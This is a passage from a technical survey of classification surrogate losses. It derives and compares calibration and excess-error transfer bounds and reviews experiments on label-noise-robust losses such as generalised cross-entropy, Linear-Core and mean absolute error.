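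### When few inputs are close calls

The Tsybakov noise condition is the standard assumption that inputs with η close to 1/2, which cause the square root, are rare. It requires the probability that |η − 1/2| ≤ r to be at most a constant times r^(α/(1 − α)), for some α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 it imposes no restriction, and as α approaches 1 it approaches Massart noise, where η stays a fixed distance away from 1/2. Equivalently, for some constant c, any classifier with excess error R disagrees with the Bayes classifier on at most a fraction cR^α of inputs.

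Suppose ψ(t) ≥ t²/2, as for the logistic loss, and let S be the excess surrogate risk. Let D be the set of inputs where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier. Then R is the average of t over D, counting zero elsewhere, and the average of t² over D is at most 2S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

R ≤ √(P(D) × 2S) ≤ √(cR^α × 2S).

Solving for R gives

R ≤ (2cS)^(1/(2 − α)).

The exponent rises from 1/2 at α = 0 towards 1 as α approaches 1. For example, if η is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then α = 1/2 and c = √2, so R ≤ 2S^(2/3). If the excess logistic risk is 0.001, the excess error is then at most 0.02, compared with at most 0.045 without the condition.

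*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves this exponent for restricted sets of models and any number of classes, assuming that the set contains a classifier as good as the Bayes classifier. The bound still includes the surrogate's minimizability gap. Bartlett and colleagues had already proved the same exponent for unrestricted models with two labels, with a constant 2 to 4 times as large for losses of this type. *Beyond Tsybakov* (Mohri and Zhong, 2025) obtains the same exponents from a weaker condition on how a given model differs from the Bayes classifier. This condition can hold even when the Tsybakov condition fails.

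These conditions don't help the hinge loss, because its transfer is already linear. Its advantage over the logistic loss is therefore smaller on data with few points whose two labels are almost equally likely.

### A straight stretch through zero

The universal square-root rate requires φ″(0) > 0, and a loss can be smooth without meeting that condition. The sigmoid loss has no curvature at zero and has linear transfer, but it is not convex. A convex loss can avoid the square-root rate if it is linear near zero and curves only further out.

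A hinge loss with a rounded corner is smooth and still gives a linear bound on the excess error. Let φ(u) be 3/4 − u for u ≤ 1/2, (1 − u)² for u between 1/2 and 1, and 0 beyond that. The slopes match where the pieces meet, and the second derivative never exceeds 2. At a score of 1/2 the conditional risk is η/4 + (1 − η)5/4 = 3/4 − t/2, which is t/2 below φ(0). So ψ(t) ≥ t/2, and the excess error is at most twice the excess surrogate risk. Mohri and Zhong warn that rounding the hinge loss with a quadratic piece generally brings back the square-root bound, but this happens only if the quadratic piece extends to u = 0.

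Their own Linear-Core losses start from a convex function Φ with Φ′(0) > 0, such as Φ(z) = ln(1 + e^z) for the logistic version or Φ(z) = e^z for the exponential one. With a = Φ(0)/Φ′(0), the loss is

- 1 − u + a for −1 ≤ u ≤ 1,
- Φ(1 − u)/Φ′(0) for u > 1,
- 2 + Φ(−1 − u)/Φ′(0) for u < −1.

The construction rescales the original loss Φ(−u) so that its slope at zero is −1, cuts it there, moves the halves apart and joins them with a straight line. The pieces all have slope −1 where they meet, so the result is convex and its gradient has no jumps. The exponential version, for example, equals 2 − u in the middle and e^(1 − u) beyond u = 1. A one-sided version continues the straight line indefinitely to the left, so the loss is no steeper for badly misclassified examples than for mildly misclassified ones.

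The proof of linear transfer is short. The loss is convex with slope −1 at zero, so it is calibrated, and the cheapest wrong-signed score costs φ(0) = 1 + a. A score of 1 has conditional risk

C(1) = ηa + (1 − η)(2 + a) = a + 2(1 − η) = a + 1 − t.

The best score costs no more than this, so ψ(t) ≥ (1 + a) − (a + 1 − t) = t. Hence

excess error ≤ excess Linear-Core risk,

the same guarantee as for the hinge loss. On a restricted but complete set of models, the inequality holds with minimizability gaps added to both sides.

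For the two-sided loss, the transfer function can also be calculated exactly. At a score of 1 + v, with v ≥ 0, the conditional risk is 1 − t plus the conditional risk of the rescaled original loss at v. Minimising over v gives

ψ(t) = t + ψ₀(t)/Φ′(0),

where ψ₀ is the transfer function of the original loss. The straight stretch contributes t, and the curved parts contribute a term of order t². There is no conflict with the universal rate, because that theorem assumes curvature at zero and the Linear-Core losses have none.

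A straight section that runs from −τ to τ instead of from −1 to 1 contributes τt instead of t, so the bound becomes excess error ≤ (excess surrogate risk)/τ. Mohri and Zhong calculated the two excess risks at a single input with η between 0.5001 and 0.6. For τ from 0.1 to 5, the excess error was roughly proportional to the excess surrogate risk, but at τ = 0.00001 the curve matched the square-root behaviour of the logistic loss. This is because the second term in the logistic version is about t², which exceeds τt unless t is below 0.00001, and the smallest t they tried was 0.0002.

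This calculation does not show that training with a Linear-Core loss reduces errors faster. At t = 0.01 and a score of zero, the excess logistic risk is 0.00005 and the excess Linear-Core risk is about 0.01. But the slopes of the two conditional risks, 0.005 and 0.01, differ only by a scale factor of 2, and gradient descent starting from zero moves the score in the right direction under either loss. The linear bound limits the error at a given excess risk, but it does not limit the number of steps needed to reach that risk.

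Linear-Core losses give up strong convexity, which would allow still faster optimisation guarantees. If η = 1/2, every score between −1 and 1 has the same conditional risk, so on that interval the loss's curvature lacks the positive lower bound that strong convexity requires. Frongillo and Waggoner's result implies that no loss can combine smoothness, strong convexity near the decision boundary and linear transfer.

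### More than two classes

A year earlier, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) found a more general solution in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*. Their construction starts from the lowest conditional risk H(η) instead of the loss. For a calibrated convex loss with two classes, ψ(t) = H(1/2) − H((1 + t)/2), so the transfer depends on the shape of H near 1/2. For the logistic loss, H is the entropy, which has a rounded top and falls quadratically from it. Cao and colleagues add the lowest achievable probability of error, min(η, 1 − η), to the entropy. This term has a sharp peak at 1/2, so the sum does too. They then construct the convex loss whose lowest conditional risk is that sum, and call it a convolutional Fenchel–Young loss after the convex analysis operation used to construct it.

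For K classes with scores θ₁, …, θ_K and true class y, the loss is

L(θ, y) = min over π of ln Σₖ exp(θₖ + 1 − πₖ) − θ_y,

where the weights πₖ are non-negative and sum to 1. Without the term 1 − πₖ this would be the cross-entropy loss. The minimisation puts weight on the highest scores until it has levelled them as far as possible. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −1, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the adjusted scores θₖ + 1 − πₖ are 1.2, 1.2 and 0. Finding the weights takes little more than sorting the scores.

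The proof of linear transfer splits the excess surrogate risk at one input into two parts. If ηₖ is the probability of class k and η_max is the largest of these probabilities, then

excess surrogate risk = KL + Σₖ πₖ(η_max − ηₖ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the true class probabilities are from those that the adjusted scores imply. The sum is the average excess error of a classifier that picks class k at random with probability πₖ. Because KL is never negative, this error is no larger than the excess surrogate risk. A classifier that always picks the class with the largest weight has an excess error of at most K times the excess surrogate risk, because the largest of K weights is at least 1/K.

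For the loss above, Cao and colleagues prove that the largest weight always belongs to the class with the largest score. It therefore doesn't need a non-standard rule to turn scores into predictions, which is Mohri and Zhong's objection to this framework. With two classes, the loss is exactly half the logistic Linear-Core loss with θ₁ − θ₂ as the score, which explains the factor of 2 in Cao and colleagues' bound. The same construction works for any target loss with finitely many labels and predictions. The factor K then becomes the number of possible predictions, although it can often be much smaller. For example, when the target loss counts the errors among ten yes/no labels, a suitable prediction rule reduces the factor from 1,024 to at most 11.

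For more than two classes, Mohri and Zhong instead add up a Linear-Core loss for each comparison between the true class and another class. Their claim that the excess error is still at most the excess surrogate risk fails with three classes. They assume in their proof that some set of scores gives every pair of classes its best margin at once. For the exponential version with class probabilities of 23/60, 20/60 and 17/60, the best margin is 1.07 between classes 1 and 2, 1.08 between classes 2 and 3, and 1.15 between classes 1 and 3. No scores can achieve all three, because the margin between classes 1 and 3 always equals the sum of the other two.

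A direct calculation confirms the failure. Scores of 0, 0.001 and −1 select class 2, which gives an excess error of 3/60 = 0.05. Their expected loss is 3.850, and the minimum is 3.833, at scores of about 1.227, 0.6 and 0, so the excess surrogate risk is only 0.017. A larger constant would not fix the bound. With probabilities of 1/3 + ε, 1/3 and 1/3 − ε, the same scores give an excess error of ε and an excess surrogate risk of about 6.75ε², so the excess error is again roughly proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate risk. Mohri and Zhong's bound for structured prediction, in which a model predicts many labels jointly, has the same problem because it includes ordinary multi-class classification as a special case.

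### Experiments with Linear-Core losses

Mohri and Zhong tested the one-sided loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They corrupted some of the labels, choosing ambiguous images more often than clear ones, and trained a ResNet-18 network for 50 epochs. They also tested generalised cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels, and tuned its parameter separately at each noise level. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

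| Labels corrupted | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Linear-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20 | 83.23 | 84.24 |
| 30% | 77.83 | 77.90 | 80.52 |
| 40% | 72.88 | 72.93 | 75.49 |
| 50% | 61.08 | 61.14 | 63.57 |
| 60% | 37.50 | 37.57 | 39.86 |

The paper's highlighted 2.6% improvement over cross-entropy is a gain of 2.61 percentage points at 40% noise. The gain is useful, but it is not evidence for linear transfer, because the linear bound does not hold for this loss with ten classes. It also does not show whether smoothness made a difference, because the comparison leaves out the hinge loss, which has the same constant slope below a margin of 1.

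Mohri and Zhong attribute the gain to that constant slope, which they say suppresses the influence of mislabelled examples. Their measurements late in training only partly support this explanation. On mislabelled examples, the gradient had a magnitude of 0.6 to 1.0 with cross-entropy and almost exactly 1.0 with the Linear-Core loss, so the Linear-Core loss made these gradients more uniform in size but not smaller.

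A small two-class experiment tests the benefit of smoothness more directly. Stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size kept oscillating around the minimum of the hinge loss, but it settled close to the minimum of the Linear-Core loss.

The largest practical gains were in speed. A structured SVM, which extends the hinge loss to whole sequences of labels, must search for the most serious violation at every training step. This search takes time proportional to the square of the number of possible labels. Mohri and Zhong's structured loss is a sum over pairs of candidate sequences, so a few randomly sampled pairs are enough to estimate its gradient. On synthetic sequences of 20 positions with 400 labels, their method processed each batch 23 times faster than the structured SVM. With 200 labels, it brought the test error below 0.35 in less than 10 seconds, while the structured SVM took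 about 250 seconds.

They also compared it with conditional random fields, a probabilistic method with the same quadratic complexity, on part-of-speech tagging of English text. When they artificially enlarged the tag set to 4,000 tags, their method reached 83% accuracy 17.4 times faster with one type of network and 15.4 times faster with another.

These speed-ups come from replacing an exact computation over all label sequences with a sum that can be sampled. They do not depend on linear transfer or smoothness. A sum of ordinary hinge losses over the same pairs could be sampled the same way, because the average of the terms' subgradients is a subgradient of their average.

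## What happens when the loss on one prediction is passed through a nonlinear function?

The Linear-Core losses reshape a margin loss by cutting it and inserting a straight piece. Applying a function to one or more existing losses on the same prediction is often simpler. For a single loss ℓ, the chain rule gives the gradient of g(ℓ) as g′(ℓ) times the gradient of ℓ, so g weights each example according to its current loss. Applying g can also preserve or destroy calibration.

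### A test for calibration

Let φ₁, …, φₙ be margin losses that never increase with the margin and have negative slopes at zero, such as the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. Combine them into

Φ(u) = F(φ₁(u), …, φₙ(u)),

where F is smooth and never falls when one of its arguments rises. Suppose also that, at the values the losses take at u = 0, F has a positive partial derivative in at least one argument. If Φ is bounded below, it is calibrated, whether or not it is convex.

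The slope of Φ at zero is the sum of the terms (∂F/∂φⱼ) × φⱼ′(0). None of these terms is positive and at least one is negative, so Φ′(0) < 0. Φ also never increases as the margin grows, because no argument of F does.

The slope test of Bartlett and colleagues assumes convexity, so a non-convex Φ needs its own argument. Take η > 1/2 and compare a wrong-signed score −s with its mirror image s:

C(−s) − C(s) = (2η − 1)(Φ(−s) − Φ(s)).

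The right-hand side is positive for every s > 0 and does not decrease as s grows. Every score of −δ or below therefore has a conditional risk at least (2η − 1)(Φ(−δ) − Φ(δ)) above H(η), the lowest achievable value. The slope of C at zero is (2η − 1)Φ′(0), which is negative, so H(η) < C(0), and if δ is small enough, C is at least C(0) for scores between −δ and 0. The conditional risk of every wrong-signed score therefore exceeds H(η) by at least some fixed positive amount, as calibration requires.

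Each condition matters. The losses e^(−u) and e^(−2u) are both calibrated, but their maximum is the uncalibrated loss of Bartlett and colleagues. It has a kink at u = 0, the only point where the two losses are equal.

A smooth maximum, (1/γ) ln(e^(γφ₁) + e^(γφ₂)), removes the kink. Both partial derivatives are 1/2 at u = 0, so the slope there is −3/2 for every γ, and the loss is calibrated. But its curvature at zero is 2.5 + γ/4, so the curvature formula from the previous section gives ψ(t) ≈ 2.25t²/(5 + γ/2) for small t. The guarantee therefore weakens as γ grows and the smooth maximum approaches the hard one, from 0.41t² at γ = 1 to 0.041t² at γ = 100.

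A smooth function can fail too, if it is flat at the loss value that corresponds to a score of zero. Suppose a designer wants to ignore examples that the model already classifies correctly, and applies F(φ) = max(0, φ − 1)² to the hinge loss. The result is u² when the margin u is negative and 0 otherwise. At a score of zero, the loss is then zero under either label, so minimising it need not favour the likelier label.

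The logarithm of the exponential loss is −u, which has slope −1 at zero but no lower bound. Dai (2024) proves in *EnsLoss* that no convex loss without a lower bound is calibrated. If some inputs always have the label +1, raising their scores drives the average loss towards minus infinity, regardless of the other inputs' scores. Dai also found that training with such losses tended to be unstable. Non-negative losses avoid the problem if F is finite when all its arguments are zero.

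The test is sufficient for calibration but not necessary. The hinge loss capped at 1 fails the test because it has a kink at zero, but it is still calibrated, with ψ(t) = t, because its best conditional risk is 1 − η for the right sign and η for the wrong one.

A special case comes from *distributionally robust* learning, in which an adversary reweights the training points to maximize the average loss. Training against this adversary is equivalent to training with a steeper loss whose slope is h(φ)φ′, where h(φ) is the weight the adversary gives to a point with loss φ. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves that the steeper loss is convex and calibrated if the original margin loss is.

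### Drawing the loss at random

A weighted average of calibrated convex losses passes the test easily. Dai's method, EnsLoss, is based on such an average, but it never writes down the losses. It only needs their slopes, because gradient descent uses nothing else. For each small batch of examples, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the margins.
2. Draw one random negative number per example (by default, minus the exponential of a standard normal variable).
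3. Match the numbers to the examples in order, so that the largest margin gets the number closest to zero.
4. Where a margin exceeds 1, divide the number by the margin, so that the slope fades.
5. Use the results as the slopes of the loss in an ordinary gradient step.

Slopes that are negative and ordered in this way always belong to some convex, calibrated loss with a lower bound. Dai proves that if the losses are drawn independently of the data, training follows their average. This average is calibrated because its slope at zero is an average of negative numbers.

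The algorithm does not quite meet that assumption, because it assigns slopes by rank. A margin of 0.5 gets the steepest slope in a batch where all other margins are larger, and the flattest in a batch where they are all smaller. The expected slope for a given margin therefore depends on the rest of the batch, so the method does not minimise a fixed margin loss even on average.

In the image experiments, Dai compared EnsLoss with the logistic, exponential and hinge losses on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and on PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node scans. On cats against dogs, the best network reached 81.13% accuracy with EnsLoss and 78.13% with the best fixed loss, the hinge. On the scans, the figures were 85.91% and 82.77%. These are gains of 3.00 and 3.14 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 3.84% and 3.79%. EnsLoss was significantly better than the hinge loss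 on 27 to 45 of the 45 pairs, depending on which of seven networks was used, and never significantly worse than any fixed loss.

On 14 tabular datasets, how EnsLoss compared with the hinge loss depended on the depth of the network. With the deepest of three networks, EnsLoss won on 13 datasets and lost on one, but with the shallowest it won on five and lost on five. Dai (2025) therefore recommends EnsLoss for images and considers it worth trying on tabular data.

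The image networks classified almost all their training examples correctly after a few epochs, whichever loss they used. The gains therefore come from better generalisation rather than fewer training errors. Calibration does not explain them, since all the fixed losses are calibrated too. Dai did not test a fixed loss with the same average shape, so the experiments do not separate the effects of randomness and shape. EnsLoss often needs more epochs than a fixed loss.

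### Losses that level off

Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct label. The cross-entropy, or log loss, is ℓ = −ln p. With two classes and p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), ℓ is the logistic loss. The function g(ℓ) = 1 − e^(−ℓ) turns the log loss into 1 − p, the probability of an error if the prediction is drawn at random from the model's probabilities. In the two-class case, this expected error is the sigmoid loss.

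With two classes, applying g therefore replaces the logistic loss's square-root transfer bound with the sigmoid loss's linear bound, excess error ≤ 2 × excess sigmoid risk. The convex losses of the previous section also have linear bounds, but the sigmoid loss is not convex, which makes it harder to optimise.

The gradient of the sigmoid loss, 1 − p, is p times the gradient of the logistic loss, −ln p. If the model gives an example probability 0.01, the example keeps only 1% of its cross-entropy gradient. Suppose that gradient descent with very small steps acts directly on the score of one such example. The score rises at speed 1 − p under the logistic loss and p(1 − p) under the sigmoid loss. Integrating the inverse speed over the score shows that raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 5.6 units of time under the logistic loss and 108.2 under the sigmoid loss, about 19 times as long.

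A larger step size does not solve this, because the problem is how fast examples move relative to each other. Under the sigmoid loss, an undecided example with p = 0.5 moves 25 times as fast as a badly misclassified one with p = 0.01. Under the logistic loss, the misclassified example moves about twice as fast as the undecided one.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise:

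L_q = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

The generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the labeled class. It approaches the cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals the expected error at q = 1. Its gradient is p^q times the cross-entropy gradient, so with the usual choice of q = 0.7, the gradient for an example with p = 0.01 is about 4% of its cross-entropy gradient.

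Generalised cross-entropy is an increasing function of the logistic loss when there are two classes, so it passes the calibration test. With more classes, setting the derivatives to zero gives optimal predicted probabilities proportional to the true ones raised to the power 1/(1 − q). The most likely class still has the highest predicted probability, but the model becomes overconfident. The transfer remains quadratic for every q below 1, with ψ(t) ≈ t²/(2^(1+q)(1 − q)) for small t, and becomes linear only at q = 1.

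The function also determines where a loss levels off. Hasan and Pal derive a loss of the form −ln(a + bp) from a prior on the label probabilities. With the weak prior in their main illustration, a is about 0.01 and b about 0.98, so the loss never exceeds 4.6. Its gradient is half that of cross-entropy at p = 0.01 and falls to 1% of it only at p = 0.0001.

Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss goes further than their smooth one. It is constant when p is at or below a threshold, which they set to 0.5, so examples below the threshold have no gradient. Early in training this would exclude most of the data, so on CIFAR-10 they train on all examples for 40 epochs before dropping low-probability ones, and then update the selection every 10 epochs.

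### Why levelling off can help with wrong labels

A very low p can mean that the model is wrong or that the label is wrong. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) gives a condition under which random labelling errors do not change which model minimises the risk.

Suppose there are K classes, and with probability ρ an example's label is replaced by one of the other K − 1, chosen at random. Call a loss symmetric if, for every prediction, its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant A. If the loss for the true label is L, the losses for the wrong labels then add up to A − L, and the expected loss under noise is

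(1 − ρ)L + ρ(A − L)/(K − 1) = ρA/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1))L.

The noisy risk is therefore a constant plus a multiple of the clean risk. The multiplier is positive if ρ < (K − 1)/K, which for ten classes means that fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. The same model then minimises both risks, for any distribution and any set of models.

The 0-1 loss is symmetric, and so is the expected error, since the values of 1 − p over all classes add up to K − 1. Cross-entropy is not. Here are two candidate models for a two-class problem, first with correct labels and then with 20% of the labels flipped at random:

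| Model | Error rate | Logistic, clean | Logistic, flipped | Sigmoid, clean | Sigmoid, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all margins are 5 | 0% | 0.007 | 1.007 | 0.007 | 0.204 |
| B: 90% of margins are 1, the rest −1 | 10% | 0.413 | 0.573 | 0.315 | 0.389 |

With flipped labels, minimising the logistic loss selects B, because each flipped label costs A 5.007. Minimising the sigmoid loss still selects A.

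The example depends on having only two models to choose from. With unrestricted models and unlimited data, minimising any calibrated loss still leads to the best classifier under uniform noise. The noise changes the probability of class j from ηⱼ to ρ/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1))ηⱼ, but the most likely class stays the same. Symmetry matters when the set of models is limited, though it does not by itself prevent a large network from memorising wrong labels in a finite sample.

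Noise also makes the better model harder to identify. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the multiple is 5/9, so a difference of 0.09 in clean risk shrinks to 0.05 in noisy risk.

In the two-class case, a convex symmetric loss must be a straight line. Symmetry requires φ(u) = A − φ(−u), and if φ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so φ is both convex and concave. A sloping line has no lower bound, so a convex symmetric loss is useful only if something else limits the scores. An example is the *unhinged loss*, 1 − u, which Ghosh and colleagues cite as robust to uniform noise.

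In practice, some labelling errors, such as labelling cats as dogs, are more common than others. For that case, Ghosh and colleagues prove robustness only under stronger conditions. Examples from each class must keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one, some model must have a clean risk of zero, and the loss must not exceed A/(K − 1).

They work with the mean absolute error, which sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). This equals 2(1 − p), twice the expected error. Their proof that it is calibrated minimises the distance between predicted and true probabilities instead of the expected loss, and so arrives at the wrong minimiser. The conclusion is still correct. If the model gives class j probability πⱼ, the excess expected loss at an input is

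2 Σⱼ πⱼ(η_max − ηⱼ),

which is zero when all the probability is on the likeliest class. The predicted class c has the largest of K probabilities, so π_c ≥ 1/K. The excess error, η_max − η_c, is therefore at most K/2 times the excess risk. The transfer is linear, but its factor grows with the number of classes.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, make any loss symmetric by dividing its value for the given label by the sum of its values for all labels, so that the normalised values always add up to 1. This also shrinks the gradient. With two classes, the normalised logistic loss at p = 0.01 has a slope of 0.0026 with respect to the score, compared with 0.0099 for the sigmoid loss and 0.99 for the logistic loss.

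A loss that is close to symmetric still has some robustness to label noise. If the sum of the loss over all labels varies by at most W, the same calculation shows that the minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean risk within ρW/(K − 1 − ρK) of the minimum. Zhang and Sabuncu show that W is (K^(1−q) − 1)/q for generalised cross-entropy. With ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, the bound is 0.11, while the loss itself can reach 1.43. For cross-entropy, W is infinite, so this calculation gives no bound.

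### From the expected error to the log loss

The expected error and the log loss are the two ends of a simple series. The geometric series gives 1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, and integrating it from p to 1 gives

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … = Σ (1 − p)^k/k.

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent predictions from the model are all wrong. The first term is the expected error, and each further term adds weight to examples the model would repeatedly get wrong.

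Feng, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Can Cross Entropy Loss Be Robust to Label Noise?*, train on the sum of the first m terms, which they call the Taylor cross-entropy. Differentiating the sum with respect to p gives a gradient weight of

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(m−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^m)/p.

The weight for the full series is 1/p. Truncating the series to m terms therefore multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 1 − (1 − p)^m, the probability that at least one of m random predictions is right. At p = 0.01, the weight is 1 for one term, 9.6 for ten terms and 100 for the full series. The truncated weight never exceeds m, whereas the weight of generalised cross-entropy, p^(q−1), grows without limit as p approaches zero.

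For two classes, the whole family passes the calibration test. The members differ in the probability they favour and in their transfer functions, calculated here for an input with η = 0.55:

| Loss | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Best probability for the label +1 | ψ(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term (expected error) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Two terms | 1.5 | 1.99 | 0.65 | 0.011 |
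| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.98 | 0.66 | 0.010 |
| Ten terms | 2.00 | 9.56 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| All terms (log loss) | 2 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.005 |

Minimising the log loss yields the true probability, and minimising the expected error puts everything on the likelier label. The others fall in between.

Adding the second term alone removes the linear transfer. When η is between 1/2 and 2/3, the conditional risk with two terms is smallest at p = 3η − 1, which gives ψ(t) = 9t²/8 for t up to 1/3. For larger t, the best p is 1 and ψ(t) = 3t/4 − 1/8, which is linear in t. The square root therefore affects only inputs where the two labels are fairly close to equally likely.

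Feng and colleagues also bound the effect of uniform noise, and their bound tightens as m falls. It is much looser than necessary because they use K − 1 as a lower bound on the sum of the losses over all labels. Each term is convex in p, so the sum is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. With ten classes and two terms, this minimum is 13.05, whereas K − 1 is only 9, and the maximum is 13.5. At 40% noise, using the true minimum reduces the bound on the excess clean risk from 0.36 to 0.036, for a loss that can reach 1.5. By this measure, the two-term loss is more robust than generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, although their gradients at p = 0.01 differ only by a factor of two.

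### Accuracy with clean and noisy labels

On clean data, the effect of training on the expected error instead of cross-entropy depends heavily on the problem. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where a small network reached 78.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 78.10% with the mean absolute error. Switching from cross-entropy to the mean absolute error lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.3% on RCV1, a collection of news articles in 50 categories, but raised it from 78.4% to 80.8% on a smaller news dataset.

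Zhang and Sabuncu found a much larger disadvantage on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Training with cross-entropy reached 39.92% accuracy after 7 epochs, but training with the mean absolute error never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 epochs. An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, so almost every CIFAR-100 example starts with about 1% of its cross-entropy gradient. Ma and colleagues also found that robust losses tend to underfit.

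With wrong labels, the ranking can reverse dramatically. When Ghosh and colleagues corrupted 60% of the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy on clean test data was 58.9% with cross-entropy and 98.0% with the mean absolute error. For harder images, these are the test accuracies, in percent, that two groups obtained with the same type of network, ResNet-34, and uniform noise:

| Dataset and noise | Experiment | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Generalised cross-entropy | Truncated series |
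|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | Zhang and Sabuncu | 87.0 | 83.7 | 89.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | Feng and colleagues | 74.9 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Zhang and Sabuncu | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Feng and colleagues | 36.7 | 65.7 | 48.3 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | Zhang and Sabuncu | 58.7 | 15.8 | 66.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | Feng and colleagues | 47.0 | 33.3 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
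| CIFAR-100, 60% | Zhang and Sabuncu | 37.4 | 7.7 | 53.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | Feng and colleagues | 19.4 | 12.3 | 39.4 | 38.3 |

The intermediate losses beat cross-entropy in every row. The mean absolute error fails on CIFAR-100 in both sets of experiments, but on CIFAR-10 it does better than cross-entropy in one set and worse in the other.

Differences in when training stops probably explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and Sabuncu report accuracy at the epoch with the best validation result, and their training curves show that a network trained with cross-entropy first learns useful patterns and only later fits the wrong labels. Early stopping therefore provides some of the protection that a saturating loss offers.

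The advantage is also smaller for more realistic noise. When Zhang and Sabuncu swapped labels between similar classes of CIFAR-10 with 40% probability, generalised cross-entropy reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for plain cross-entropy. Truncating the generalised loss raised accuracy to 82.3%, but correcting cross-entropy with the true confusion probabilities, which are rarely known in practice, gave 88.1%. They suggest that the network became confident about wrong labels because the classes were so similar, in which case a loss that relies on low p to detect errors cannot help. With the same kind of noise, Feng and colleagues found that the truncated series was only 0.6 points better than cross-entropy.

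The benefit was even smaller in Mohri and Zhong's Linear-Core experiments, where ambiguous images were the most likely to be mislabelled. In these experiments, generalised cross-entropy was never more than 0.07 points better than cross-entropy.

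## Why is cross-entropy already a smooth nonlinear combination?

The functions in the previous section mostly reshaped one loss at a time. With more than two classes, plain cross-entropy already combines several losses, one for each wrong class, and it combines them nonlinearly instead of adding them.

Suppose a model gives K classes the scores s₁, …, s_K, and the true class is y. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(sₖ) by the sum of all K of them, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Dividing through by e^(s_y) gives

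cross-entropy = ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − s_y)),

where j runs over the wrong classes. Now compare the true class with one wrong class at a time. The margin of that comparison is s_y − sⱼ, and its logistic loss is ℓⱼ = ln(1 + e^(sⱼ − s_y)). So e^(sⱼ − s_y) equals e^(ℓⱼ) − 1, and

cross-entropy = ln(1 + Σⱼ (e^(ℓⱼ) − 1)).

With two classes there is only one ℓⱼ, and the logarithm undoes the exponential. With more classes the formula is a smooth maximum, because the exponentials make the largest losses dominate and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale.

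### Between the largest loss and the sum

The quantity aⱼ = e^(ℓⱼ) − 1 is always positive. The product of all the terms (1 + aⱼ) expands to 1 + Σⱼ aⱼ, plus other positive terms when there are three or more classes. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the ℓⱼ, and the logarithm of 1 + Σⱼ aⱼ is the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is therefore smaller than the sum of the pairwise logistic losses when there are three or more classes, and equal to it when there are two.

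Cross-entropy is also at least as large as any single ℓⱼ, because 1 + Σⱼ aⱼ ≥ 1 + aⱼ. If the prediction is wrong (counting ties as errors), some wrong class scores at least as high as the true one, so its ℓⱼ is at least ln 2. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is then at least 1, so it is an upper bound on the multiclass 0-1 loss, and a tighter one than the sum of the ℓⱼ divided by ln 2. The same formula can combine one loss per task to bound the joint 0-1 loss.

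A third way to combine the comparisons is to keep only the worst one. The Crammer-Singer loss does this with hinge losses: it is the largest of max(0, 1 − (s_y − sⱼ)) over the wrong classes. Here are the three combinations for ten classes, with the two logistic versions divided by ln 2:

| Scores of the nine wrong classes | 0-1 loss | Sum | Smooth maximum (cross-entropy) | Hard maximum (Crammer-Singer) |
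|---|---|---|---|---|
| All level with the true class | 1 | 9 | 3.32 | 1 |
| One is 3 ahead, eight are 3 behind | 1 | 4.96 | 4.43 | 4 |
| All are 3 ahead | 1 | 39.58 | 7.51 | 4 |
| All are 3 behind | 0 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0 |

With 10 classes and all scores equal, each ℓⱼ is ln 2, so the sum is 9 ln 2 and cross-entropy is ln 10. With 1,000 classes, the two losses divided by ln 2 would be 999 and 9.97. A mistake adds to the sum once for every wrong class that scores above the correct one, but it adds to the 0-1 loss only once. When only one wrong class scores close to or above the correct class, the sum and cross-entropy are almost equal.

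The gradients differ in the same way. Raising the true class's score lowers cross-entropy at a rate of one minus that class's probability, which is at most 1, but lowers the sum at a rate of up to K − 1. With ten classes, the gradient from a badly misclassified example can therefore be up to nine times as large under the sum.

This can change which model wins. Models A and B below compete on one sample of ten-class examples, and C and D on another:

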